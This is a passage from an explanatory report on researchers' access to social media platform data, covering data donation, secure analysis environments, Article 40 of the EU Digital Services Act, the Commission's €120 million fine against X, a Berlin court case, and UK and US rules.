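The January coverage study faced the same conflict because its comparison required scraping, which TikTok's and Meta's terms prohibit, and combining research data with other sources, which they restrict. Bekavac and Mayer argue that researchers who rely only on a platform's own tools cannot discover what those tools leave out. EU law already gave some researchers a right to public platform data when the study began, but Meta and TikTok provide that data mainly through the interfaces the study tested. Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs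 Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour in Britain for scraping in the public interest.

### Data donation

The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. They can pass that copy to researchers, who then don't need a research interface or a scraper. The copy can cover months before the study began and can include activity on phones, which the browser extensions in earlier studies missed.

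The exports are often much less useful than this suggests. Stravato Emes reports that they can be incomplete and that their format varies and changes. TikTok's exports list the times and web addresses of videos, but not the videos or their descriptions, so researchers have to look up each video, and some will no longer be available. If losses match those in the January study, about 230 of 1,000 links would stop working within weeks. Videos that broke TikTok's rules would probably be overrepresented among those missing.

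A list of links also doesn't show why a donor saw each video. The For You feed may have recommended it, or the donor may have searched for it or opened a link from a friend. Suppose a donor watched 200 gambling videos, 150 from recommendations and 50 from searches. Counting all 200 as recommended would overstate the feed's contribution by a third. Even a correct count measures only exposure under the ranked feed, so researchers still need a baseline to compare it with.

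TikTok's research interface could supply some of the missing descriptions and the posts of followed accounts. But its terms forbid combining research data with outside information about individual users, as a study of donated histories would need to do. Boutopoulou recommends standardising donation and eventually letting people share data continuously, which would leave less time for links to expire.

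### Privacy and secure analysis

Platforms have good reasons to limit access. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app. Facebook settled the case with the FTC for $5 billion and later cited the settlement in its dispute with NYU (*Facebook’s excuses for shutting down research ring hollow*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2021). Public data can also cause harm, because someone could combine it with other records to identify people. Exposure logs are more sensitive, since a list of everything a person has seen could reveal their health, politics or sexuality. Deletion requirements protect people who remove a post because they no longer want anyone to have it.

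Secure analysis environments reduce these risks by keeping the data on controlled computers. Meta lets researchers choose between its own system and a virtual enclave run by SOMAR, an outside data archive. Researchers run their programs there and export results, often after a review, instead of individual records. This makes large leaks much less likely, and a reviewer can block a table that would identify someone.

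The same controls make research harder. Researchers may need approval for their code and can use only certain software. According to its December 2024 documentation, Meta also barred them from uploading data to its platform, so they could not combine volunteers' recordings with the Content Library there. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion* reports that two civil-society groups found both TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment and its research interface dysfunctional and restrictive.

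Strict controls are easier to justify for exposure logs than for public posts, which anyone can read on the platform, yet the environments mostly contain public posts. Meta could use these environments to answer questions about exposure without releasing any individual's history. A researcher could submit a list of politicians' accounts and receive daily counts of how many users in a ranked group and in a chronological group saw at least one post from those accounts. Meta would have to withhold small counts and block queries that overlap too closely. If one query covered 500 users and another covered all but one of them, the difference between the two counts would reveal whether the omitted user had seen the posts.

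## The EU right of access to platform data

Meta and TikTok decide what their research interfaces contain, and neither supplies exposure logs. Article 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) now lets researchers apply for such records through a public authority. The Act also requires the largest online services to assess and reduce the harm they may cause.

### Who must share data, and for what research

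Article 40 applies to very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission designates each service, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company. The first round, in April 2023, covered 17 platforms and two search engines, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google Search, according to PPC Land's *systemic risk*. The Commission added WhatsApp in January 2026 because its Channels feature had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU. Smaller services have no duties under Article 40, regardless of how they rank their feeds.

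Researchers can use Article 40 only to study systemic risks in the EU. The Act does not explicitly define that term, as the media research centre CMPF points out, but Article 34 lists four categories that every very large service must assess at least once a year:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression, media pluralism and non-discrimination
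- harm to civic discourse, elections or public security
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

Companies must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects these risks, and must analyse the effect of "amplification" of illegal content and of content that breaks their own rules. Article 34 names no baseline for amplification, so a company could choose one that makes the ratio look small. Most political posts are lawful and break no rules, so a study of them would rely on the third category. *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*, a report by the civil-liberties group Liberties, discusses unequal amplification of content from electoral rivals as a risk in this category.

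### Public and non-public data

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers data already visible on the service, and paragraph 4 covers non-public data. Researchers who want non-public data apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the Act in an EU country. If it approves them, they become "vetted researchers" for one project.

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
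|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers with or without a research organisation, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Other conditions | Independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, data security, and no more data than the research needs | The same, plus a commitment to publish the results free of charge |
| Purpose | Understanding systemic risks | Understanding systemic risks and assessing the platform's measures against them |
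| Data | Whatever is publicly accessible on the service, in real time where technically possible | Any type of data, if the research needs it |
| Who decides | The platform | The coordinator in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the coordinator's decision, then a delivery date set by the coordinator |

The term "research organisation" covers more than universities. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), guidance from the Irish coordinator, explains that the term may include civil society groups that carry out scientific research for a public-interest mission. A journalist who is not affiliated with such an organisation can still request public data.

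The two paragraphs also differ in purpose. A team testing whether a platform's emergency measures had reduced misinformation during an election would have a stronger case for access under paragraph 4, because paragraph 12 does not mention assessing such measures.

Researchers have less procedural protection when they ask for public data. No coordinator can make the request for them, and the Act sets no limit in days for "undue delay". Researchers can report a platform's refusal to a coordinator or the Commission. But the Commission looks for systemic infringements and gives no opinion on individual cases, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

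### From application to data

The Act left the detailed procedure for accessing non-public data to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, usually called the delegated act. The European Commission adopted it on 2 July 2025, and it has been in force since 29 October 2025.

Researchers can start with the catalogue that each very large service must publish. It describes data they may request, how the data is structured and how the company proposes to give access. The catalogue does not have to be complete, and researchers may request data it leaves out. But van de Kerkhof (2025) objects in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that they may not know such data exists.

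The lead researcher then submits a separate application for each platform through the Commission's online portal. In each one, the researcher names the data and explains why the research needs it, who is funding it, what could go wrong with privacy or security, and how the team will prevent that. If the data is also available elsewhere, such as through a research interface, the team has to justify applying for it. Evidence that the other source is unreliable can be enough, so Bekavac and Mayer's tests of Meta's and TikTok's interfaces could help applicants.

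The research team can apply directly to the coordinator in the platform's country or to the one in its own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. In both cases, the coordinator in the platform's country decides. It checks every researcher's affiliation and independence, the funding, the need for the data and the safeguards, and may consult independent experts and data protection authorities.

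If the application passes, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which states when access must begin and end and how the platform must provide it. The coordinator also publishes a summary on the portal, so later applicants can see what others have obtained.

The platform can ask for changes only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets. It has to propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the same purpose. If it disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The platform can also go to court at any time.

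| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Platform and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Platform and coordinator | At most 40 working days |
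| Confirm that access has begun | Platform | 3 working days after giving access |

Van de Kerkhof calculates that the process takes at most 150 working days without delays, the sum of periods of 80, 15, 15 and 40 days. That total omits the 25 working days for requesting and starting mediation. It also counts the two 15-day periods in working days, although the Act specifies only "days". If those are calendar days, the steps up to the end of mediation can take about 33 weeks, not counting public holidays. The coordinator can also extend its first deadline, and the platform then needs time to deliver the data. Van de Kerkhof warns that researchers on fixed-term grants may receive data after their funding has ended.

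The coordinator decides whether the platform sends the data to the researchers or lets them analyse it in a secure environment, which the platform or another organisation may run. The operator of a secure environment must give each researcher an individual login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power for the project.

The platform must also supply codebooks and other documentation researchers need to understand the data. It may not restrict standard analytical tools or impose its own rules on refreshing and deleting data in ways that hinder the research, unless the reasoned request allows this. Researchers would therefore avoid some of the restrictions in Meta's and TikTok's own research tools.

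### Repeating Twitter's comparison

Suppose a university team wants to use the method of Twitter's 2021 study to test whether a platform's ranked feed amplifies some French parties more than others. The team would cite the risk to civic discourse and elections and request four kinds of data. Coimisiún na Meán would decide on the request because the platform has its main EU establishment in Ireland. Recital 13, in the explanatory introduction to the delegated act, gives examples of data that researchers can request.

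| Data | Why the team needs it | Does recital 13 mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure logs showing which users saw which legislators' posts, when and in which feed | To calculate each party's reach | Yes, as individual-level content exposure |
| Each user's assignment to the holdout group or the ranked feed | To compare the two groups | Not by name |
| Results of feature tests | To see what particular ranking changes did | Yes, as results of A/B tests |
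| Lists of whom users follow | To simulate a chronological feed if necessary | Yes, as relationship networks |

The example in recital 13 closest to a holdout assignment covers tests of new features before their deployment. A holdout group like Twitter's instead keeps some users off a feature that everyone else already has. Researchers should still be able to request holdout assignments, because the recital's list is not exhaustive and Coimisiún na Meán's guidance allows applications for any type of data that meets the Act's conditions.

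The team also has to decide how detailed the data should be. Measuring amplification by reach requires only daily totals, such as how many people in each group saw at least one post by a party's legislators. Totals are less sensitive than individual records and easier to justify, but they cannot show whether legislators in the same party share audiences or whether the result differs between left-wing and right-wing users. If the team asks for totals and later wants individual records, it has to apply again and may wait another 80 working days.

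It would therefore make sense for the team to start by requesting individual records without names, for analysis in a secure environment. A list of the political posts someone has seen may reveal their opinions, so the team would probably need a legal basis for handling data that EU privacy law specially protects. It would also have to show that it had assessed the risks to users.

The coordinator could reject the application, for example because it thought that totals were enough. If the coordinator approved it, the platform might reply that the logs no longer existed. The coordinator's 80 working days are about 112 calendar days, so if the platform deletes exposure logs after 90 days, logs from the day of the application could be gone before the platform receives the request. The delegated act does not require platforms to preserve data while an application is pending. A team studying an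 election should therefore apply months beforehand and ask for data from a future period.

The platform might instead argue that its experiment records would reveal trade secrets. It could then offer daily totals or access on its own computers. In deciding, the coordinator has to consider how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether a secure environment would prevent it. According to recital 21, commercial considerations should not lead to automatic refusal, though they can justify stricter conditions.

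### When no holdout group exists

Paragraph 4 gives researchers access to data but does not require a platform to run an experiment for them. Under Recital 21, a platform may be justified in claiming that it cannot provide data because the data does not exist. If the platform has never kept users off its ranked feed, researchers cannot repeat the 2021 study in its original form.

Even an existing holdout group may be too small. Twitter's researchers included only countries with at least 100,000 accounts in the holdout group. A platform that withheld ranking from 1% of its users would need ten million users in a country to reach that threshold. France might have enough, but a country with three million users would have a holdout group of only 30,000.

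The platform might offer results from ordinary feature tests, but these don't compare its ranking with a chronological feed. Suppose it gave replies more weight for some randomly chosen users, and the share who saw a party's posts rose from 10% to 12%. This shows amplification of 20%, but only relative to the earlier ranking.

The team could also use exposure logs and follow lists to simulate a chronological feed. This would be more accurate than the simulation of Italian Twitter by Pisani and colleagues, who had to infer follows from retweets. But the simulated feed would still include accounts that people had found through the ranked feed.

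Researchers could also recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to the ranked feed or to the platform's alternative, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X. With the volunteers' permission, the team could request their exposure logs, which would show what they saw on their phones and computers. In the delegated act's recitals, the Commission expects researchers to combine platform data with other sources. The experiment would be smaller than Twitter's and would depend on who volunteered, but it would not require a holdout group.

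### Ranking disclosures, alternative feeds and regulators' powers

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, which means automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests. Volunteers and sock puppets can use this version as a baseline. A platform could offer a chronological feed or a list of the most popular posts in the country, and these would be very different baselines. Researchers therefore need to find out how the feed works and check whether it changes during the study. Article 38 does not require this version to be the default, so people who choose it may differ from other users.

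Article 27 of the *Digital Services Act* requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. The description must include the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed.

Auditors can use such a description to decide what to test. If a platform says that replies matter more than likes, they can check whether posts that attract arguments gain exposure. But Article 27 does not require platforms to disclose exact weights, so a platform could change a weight enough to reorder people's feeds without changing the description.

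Regulators have stronger powers under paragraphs 1 and 3 of Article 40. The Commission and the coordinator in the platform's country can demand data needed to check compliance with the Act and require the company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. They may use the data only to check compliance, so they cannot simply pass it to researchers. But platforms' duties to researchers are part of the Act, so a coordinator could arguably use these powers to test a company's claim that it has no holdout group.

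Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors all relevant data. They must publish the audit report and the results of their risk assessments, though they may remove confidential information. They must keep the supporting documents for the risk assessments for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. Regulators can therefore obtain any measurements of amplification a company made for a risk assessment, even if the public version omits them.

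### Objections to the access rules

Van de Kerkhof objects that the delegated act leaves unclear whether "data" includes internal policy documents or information a platform infers about its users, such as their likely politics. Recital 13 partly resolves this, because its examples include data used to personalise recommendations. An inferred interest that affects someone's feed seems to fit that description. It is less clear whether "data" covers a memo about ranking policy, or an inferred political label that the platform records but does not use.

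*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls the act's systemic risks broad and ambiguous. Van de Kerkhof adds that access depends on how the coordinator in the platform's country interprets them. Ireland's regulator has particular influence because most very large social media platforms have their EU base there. But Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, found that many of the difficulties were practical, and that researchers could work on possible cases despite the vague definitions. A broad list of risks probably helps a study of party amplification, since the category of electoral processes plainly covers the subject.

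The requirement to study risks in the EU is more restrictive. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025) points out that researchers anywhere in the world can apply, but their research has to concern the EU. Of the seven countries in Twitter's study, only France, Germany and Spain are EU members. The largest difference between parties was in Canada, and a team investigating why would have to show that it needed Canadian data to understand a risk in the EU.

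Companies are reasonably concerned about trade secrets, because a competitor could learn from detailed ranking data. To address this, the rules allow coordinators to require secure environments and platforms to propose alternatives. Researchers, in turn, worry that a company might claim not to have data it would rather not share. Van de Kerkhof sees little opportunity for a researcher or coordinator to verify such a claim, especially since the catalogue can be incomplete. Under the delegated act, the coordinator can demand more information and must consider whether the company has substantiated its reasons, but a coordinator without technical staff may find them hard to judge.

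The most serious privacy objection is that users do not individually agree to the release of their records. Van de Kerkhof worries about universities in countries with weak data protection or heavy political pressure on researchers. The draft delegated act required coordinators to consult data protection authorities, but the final version only allows them to. Under the final version, EU privacy law still applies, transfers abroad need an appropriate legal mechanism, and a coordinator can require that the data never leave a secure environment. These safeguards greatly reduce the risk of a leak, though a researcher working inside the environment could still misuse what they see.

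Privacy protection also makes the results harder to check. According to Coimisiún na Meán, vetted researchers may not share the data with reviewers or anyone else outside the approved team. Anyone reproducing the French study would have to file a new application, and the platform would need to have kept the data.

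## How access has worked in practice

Researchers have had a right to public platform data since 2023 and a way to request non-public data since October 2025. Platforms have been the main obstacle to getting public data, and X is the best-documented case. Regulators had not approved any application for non-public data by mid-September 2026, so platforms had not yet had to provide any.

### The fine against X

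The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) was its first finding that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The rest was for an inadequate archive of advertisements and for paid blue checkmarks that misled users.

The Commission's reasoning became public on 28 January 2026, when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives posted a partly redacted copy of the decision. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the parts that concern researchers. For five months after the duty to share public data took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. X told the Commission about only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time.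 The company often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. It sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants but gave them two weeks to reply to it.

X's approval rate in May 2024 was 4.7%. Most of the other figures in the published copy are blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate later rose. Some later accounts nevertheless give 4.7% as X's general rate.

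The Commission counted a processing time of more than two months as undue delay, which gives researchers a concrete limit that the Act does not set.

X had also interpreted the eligibility rules too strictly, in the Commission's view. The Act says researchers must use public data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X took this to mean that a project had to be directly and exclusively about such risks, and had to study X's own systems, not what bad actors did on the platform. X could therefore have rejected a team comparing the amplification of German and Canadian parties because half its data came from outside the EU.

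X also turned down researchers based outside the EU, citing data protection. The Commission replied that the research has to concern the EU, but the researcher can be based elsewhere. If data leaves the EU, X has to ensure the transfer complies with privacy law.

Successful applicants got the equivalent of a subscription that X sold for $5,000 a month. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, they could collect a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of the monthly allowance under Twitter's old academic programme. At that rate, collecting the 40.3 million election posts that Li and Gao studied would have taken over three years. X steered rejected applicants towards its paid plans. The Commission found that the quotas were too low and that charging for access unlawfully restricted research, but it did not find that the six-month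 limit was a breach.

X's terms also banned scraping. The Commission decided that a platform cannot ban scraping by researchers who meet the Act's conditions, and that these researchers do not need the platform's permission first. This is the Commission's most important finding for measuring amplification, because sock-puppet audits record feeds by scraping.

### The charge of censorship

The House committee presented the document as the EU's "full secret censorship decision" and followed it with a 160-page report and a hearing. The decision's cover marks it as sensitive and restricts its distribution, but Marsh and Seiling point out that the Commission must publish a version of every such decision, after considering the rights of the parties named in it.

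They also dispute the committee's claim that the EU wanted X's internal data. The fine concerned posts that anyone could read on X, and that X sold in bulk to anyone who paid. Seiling keeps a record of researchers' applications that the Commission used as evidence, and so has an interest in the matter, but the Act clearly distinguishes public data from internal data.

The charge of censorship is weak against this part of the fine, because giving researchers copies of public posts does not remove or demote any of them. The charge is stronger against the Act's separate requirement that platforms reduce risks to civic discourse, because a cautious company might comply by demoting lawful political posts. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the fine was lower than expected but still set to raise tensions with the White House.

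### What X has promised

X had 90 working days to propose how it would fix its advertising archive and researcher access. The European Commission accepted a revised plan on 15 July 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and change its terms so they no longer prohibit these researchers from scraping it. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit of them.

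The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had found the plan insufficient in June, mainly because of its provisions for the audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must consider when carrying it out.

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, argue that X's plan covers who gets access but barely covers what data they get. X has promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining the term. For comparison, Meta's interface allows 1,000 queries a week, and downloading the comments on a handful of viral posts could use them all.

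Under the plan, X will stop forbidding scraping by contract, but it could still block researchers' software by technical means. The plan also doesn't settle which posts count as publicly accessible. Bekavac and Palmieri think the term should cover everything a platform recommends, together with all the metadata it sends to users' devices. Under that definition, researchers' right of access would cover sock-puppet recordings of a For You feed. A narrower definition might cover only posts that people can find without logging in.

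The audit could check little more than whether X has an application form and charges no fee. Bekavac and Palmieri propose that the auditor instead compare what X's interface returns with what users see, as Bekavac had done for TikTok and Instagram. If the feeds of test accounts contained 10,000 posts and the interface returned 6,000 of them, the audit would report 60% coverage, regardless of how quickly X had approved the application.

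No evidence had emerged by the end of July that the plan had given anyone access. Samuel (2026) reported in *X's Data Access Remedies* that X had not granted direct access to any researcher in Seiling's record of applications. But researchers choose whether to report their applications there, and even if X approved 4.7% of applications, a set of 20 would contain no approvals about 38% of the time. The record also mostly reflects X's old procedure. Samuel concluded that the only way to test the new procedure was to apply.

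X has also appealed against the Commission's decision, and the case was still pending on 30 July. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of researchers, has asked the court to let it take part. Samuel suspects that X may have offered the plan only to avoid daily penalties. If X wins its appeal, it may no longer have to keep its promises.

### Meta, TikTok and other platforms

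In October 2025, the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. A company can reply to preliminary findings or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) summarised its enforcement of researcher access. It mentioned several proceedings, commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, and the fine on X, but no decision against Meta or TikTok.

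Both companies have working interfaces, but these omit many posts that users saw, so a case against either company would probably have to deal more with data quality. The decision on X is only a partial precedent because most of it concerns applications for access.

Researchers also seem to have difficulty getting data from platforms other than X. For its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán collected answers from 116 researchers between March and May 2025. Of the 27 who had used a large platform's own access programme, two received all the data they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received none. These numbers are small, and the regulator recruited respondents through research networks, so the results may not be typical.

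### Suing a platform at home

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit group in Berlin, took X to court instead of relying on the Commission, whose case against X took years. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court ordered X to give DRI access to public data through its API until 30 June, with no quota, for research on the Hungarian elections.

*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) recounts the case from the winning side. DRI had sued X once before, over a project on German elections, and lost because it had waited too long. It had asked for an interim order, which a court can make within weeks but only if the matter is urgent. German courts tend to doubt that a matter is urgent if the applicant waits more than one or two months after learning of the problem.

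The Commission treats a delay as undue after two months, but a German court might no longer consider a case urgent if the researcher has waited that long for a reply. For the Hungarian project, DRI gave X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

X argued that DRI should have sued in Ireland, where X has its European base. EU rules normally require people to sue a company where it is established, and the Digital Services Act makes no exception. The judge in DRI's first case had nevertheless accepted that a Berlin court could hear the claim. In the second case, a different judge at the same court agreed with X and rejected the claim, and DRI appealed.

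The higher court allowed DRI to sue in Germany under an exception for torts, which are civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. It treated the refusal of data as a tort. Litigation in Ireland is expensive and the loser can face large costs, so few research projects could afford the risk of suing there.

The court also confirmed that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues believe this is the first time a court anywhere has recognised such a right. The court rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political objectives.

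The ruling does not bind other German courts, though they often follow higher courts in practice, and courts in other countries are even freer to disagree. It covers only public data, so it does not help researchers who want exposure logs or experiment records. If Ireland rejects a researcher's application for non-public data, Irish law applies.

### Requests for non-public data

Before applications for non-public data opened, 103 researchers in the Irish survey planned to apply within a year. They expected to submit 602 applications between them, 448 of those in the first six months. By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after applications opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications.

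The survey had asked what might stop people from applying:

| Expected obstacle | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Securing stable funding | 58% |
| The application process | 47% |
| Meeting the compliance requirements | 45% |
| Legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying large platforms | 43% |
| Lack of infrastructure and legal resources at their organisation | 33% |
| Repercussions because of the research topic | 23% |

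Only 16% of respondents had full funding for their planned applications, and only 39% had access to the kind of secure environment a regulator may require for sensitive data. These answers make the shortfall less surprising. The survey probably also exaggerated demand by attracting the keenest researchers.

None of the 49 applications had led to access by 20 May. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports a Commission official as saying that regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start. According to Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, regulators had still not approved any requests by 16 September. Bruns (2026) summarises her conference talk from that day in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Weller said that regulators were questioning applicants over several rounds before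 they would consider approving a request. She also described the data catalogues that platforms must publish as underdeveloped and highly superficial.

So no project on ranking had been approved either. The Commission listed illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features among the main subjects of the first 49 applications. Some of these projects may touch on ranking, since a study of how illegal content spreads could measure how much of its exposure came from recommendations. Applications about political amplification may also still come, because 42% of researchers in the survey had named elections, civic discourse and public security as their main subject, and 55% had expected to request data on platforms' systems or governance.

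### A rejected application

One rejected project concerned political amplification. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their team's request for TikTok data on Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which paid influencers and live streams seemed to have given some candidates unfair exposure. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission's portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria.

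According to the rejection, the team had not:

- proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers
- shown clearly enough that they were independent of commercial interests
- shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential
- justified the data and periods they asked for
- explained what they would publish and how that would protect personal data

The first failure occurred because the team's proof of affiliation was not in an official language of the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, although all its members worked full-time at Dutch universities. Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers to apply through their own country's regulator, partly because that regulator can more easily judge their affiliation. But in this case the Dutch regulator's assessment was only an opinion, and the documents still had to satisfy the Irish regulator.

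The other failures are harder to judge from outside, because only the applicants have described them. The applicants had used the same data-security standards that had won them research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi now think that an Article 40 application is a legal procedure, which a university's lawyers, data-protection officers and security staff should help prepare from the start. They also blame themselves for applying before the regulators had published much guidance. Ireland's guidance for applicants came out in February 2026, the month of the rejection.

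Such strict vetting is reasonable for records of what individuals saw. It is harder to justify for the public TikTok posts included in this request, which the team asked for because TikTok's research interface had not supplied them reliably. The team also requested reported content, internal moderation guidelines and data on sharing outside TikTok. None of these shows how often the feed displayed a candidate's videos. Approval would therefore have helped explain how the candidates used paid promotion, but it would not have provided an amplification ratio.

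Ireland's regulator is responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its survey, including the seven that researchers most wanted to study. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that incomplete applications take up space in its queue. The companies have not yet had a chance to object that data is secret or does not exist. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a note by Matheson, a law firm that advises on the process, suggests that a company that wants to block a request entirely may have to appeal in Ireland soon after receiving it. The first approved request could therefore go to court before any data is released.

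### Britain and the United States

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that require online services to give researchers information about online safety, but ministers have not yet made them. Until they do, researchers depend on what platforms offer, on scraping and on volunteers.

In September 2026, a taskforce funded by the public body Smart Data Research UK recommended clearer legal guidance on scraping in the public interest, standardised data donation, and a new statutory body between researchers and platforms (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). This body could accredit researchers, manage the data and provide secure access. It might spare each university some of the legal and security work on which the Dutch application failed. But creating the body would require a law, and its value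 for measuring amplification would depend on whether it could obtain exposure logs.

The regulator Ofcom already has strong powers to demand data for its own use. TikTok, X and Meta challenged its requests in the High Court, saying that collecting the data would cost millions of pounds, but they lost. LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* reports that the companies must provide figures on how many users, including children, were exposed to content that the companies later moderated. These figures would show whether exposure to harmful content is falling, but not how much of that exposure ranking caused, because the reported request includes no baseline feed.

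Boutopoulou, the lead author of the taskforce's report, gives a current example of why independent researchers need data too. In August 2026, Meta agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, subject to a court's approval, and the British government expects similar protections for users in Britain. Without access to platform data, outsiders will find it hard to check whether these protections work.

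Researchers in the United States have no general right of access to platform data. A bipartisan group of senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but it did not become law. The bill would have required platforms to give data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved.

American researchers can use the EU's rules to study risks in the EU, and 13% of the researchers in the Irish survey were based in the United States. A team at an American university could request X's data on a German election, but would have no equivalent right to data on an election in its own state.
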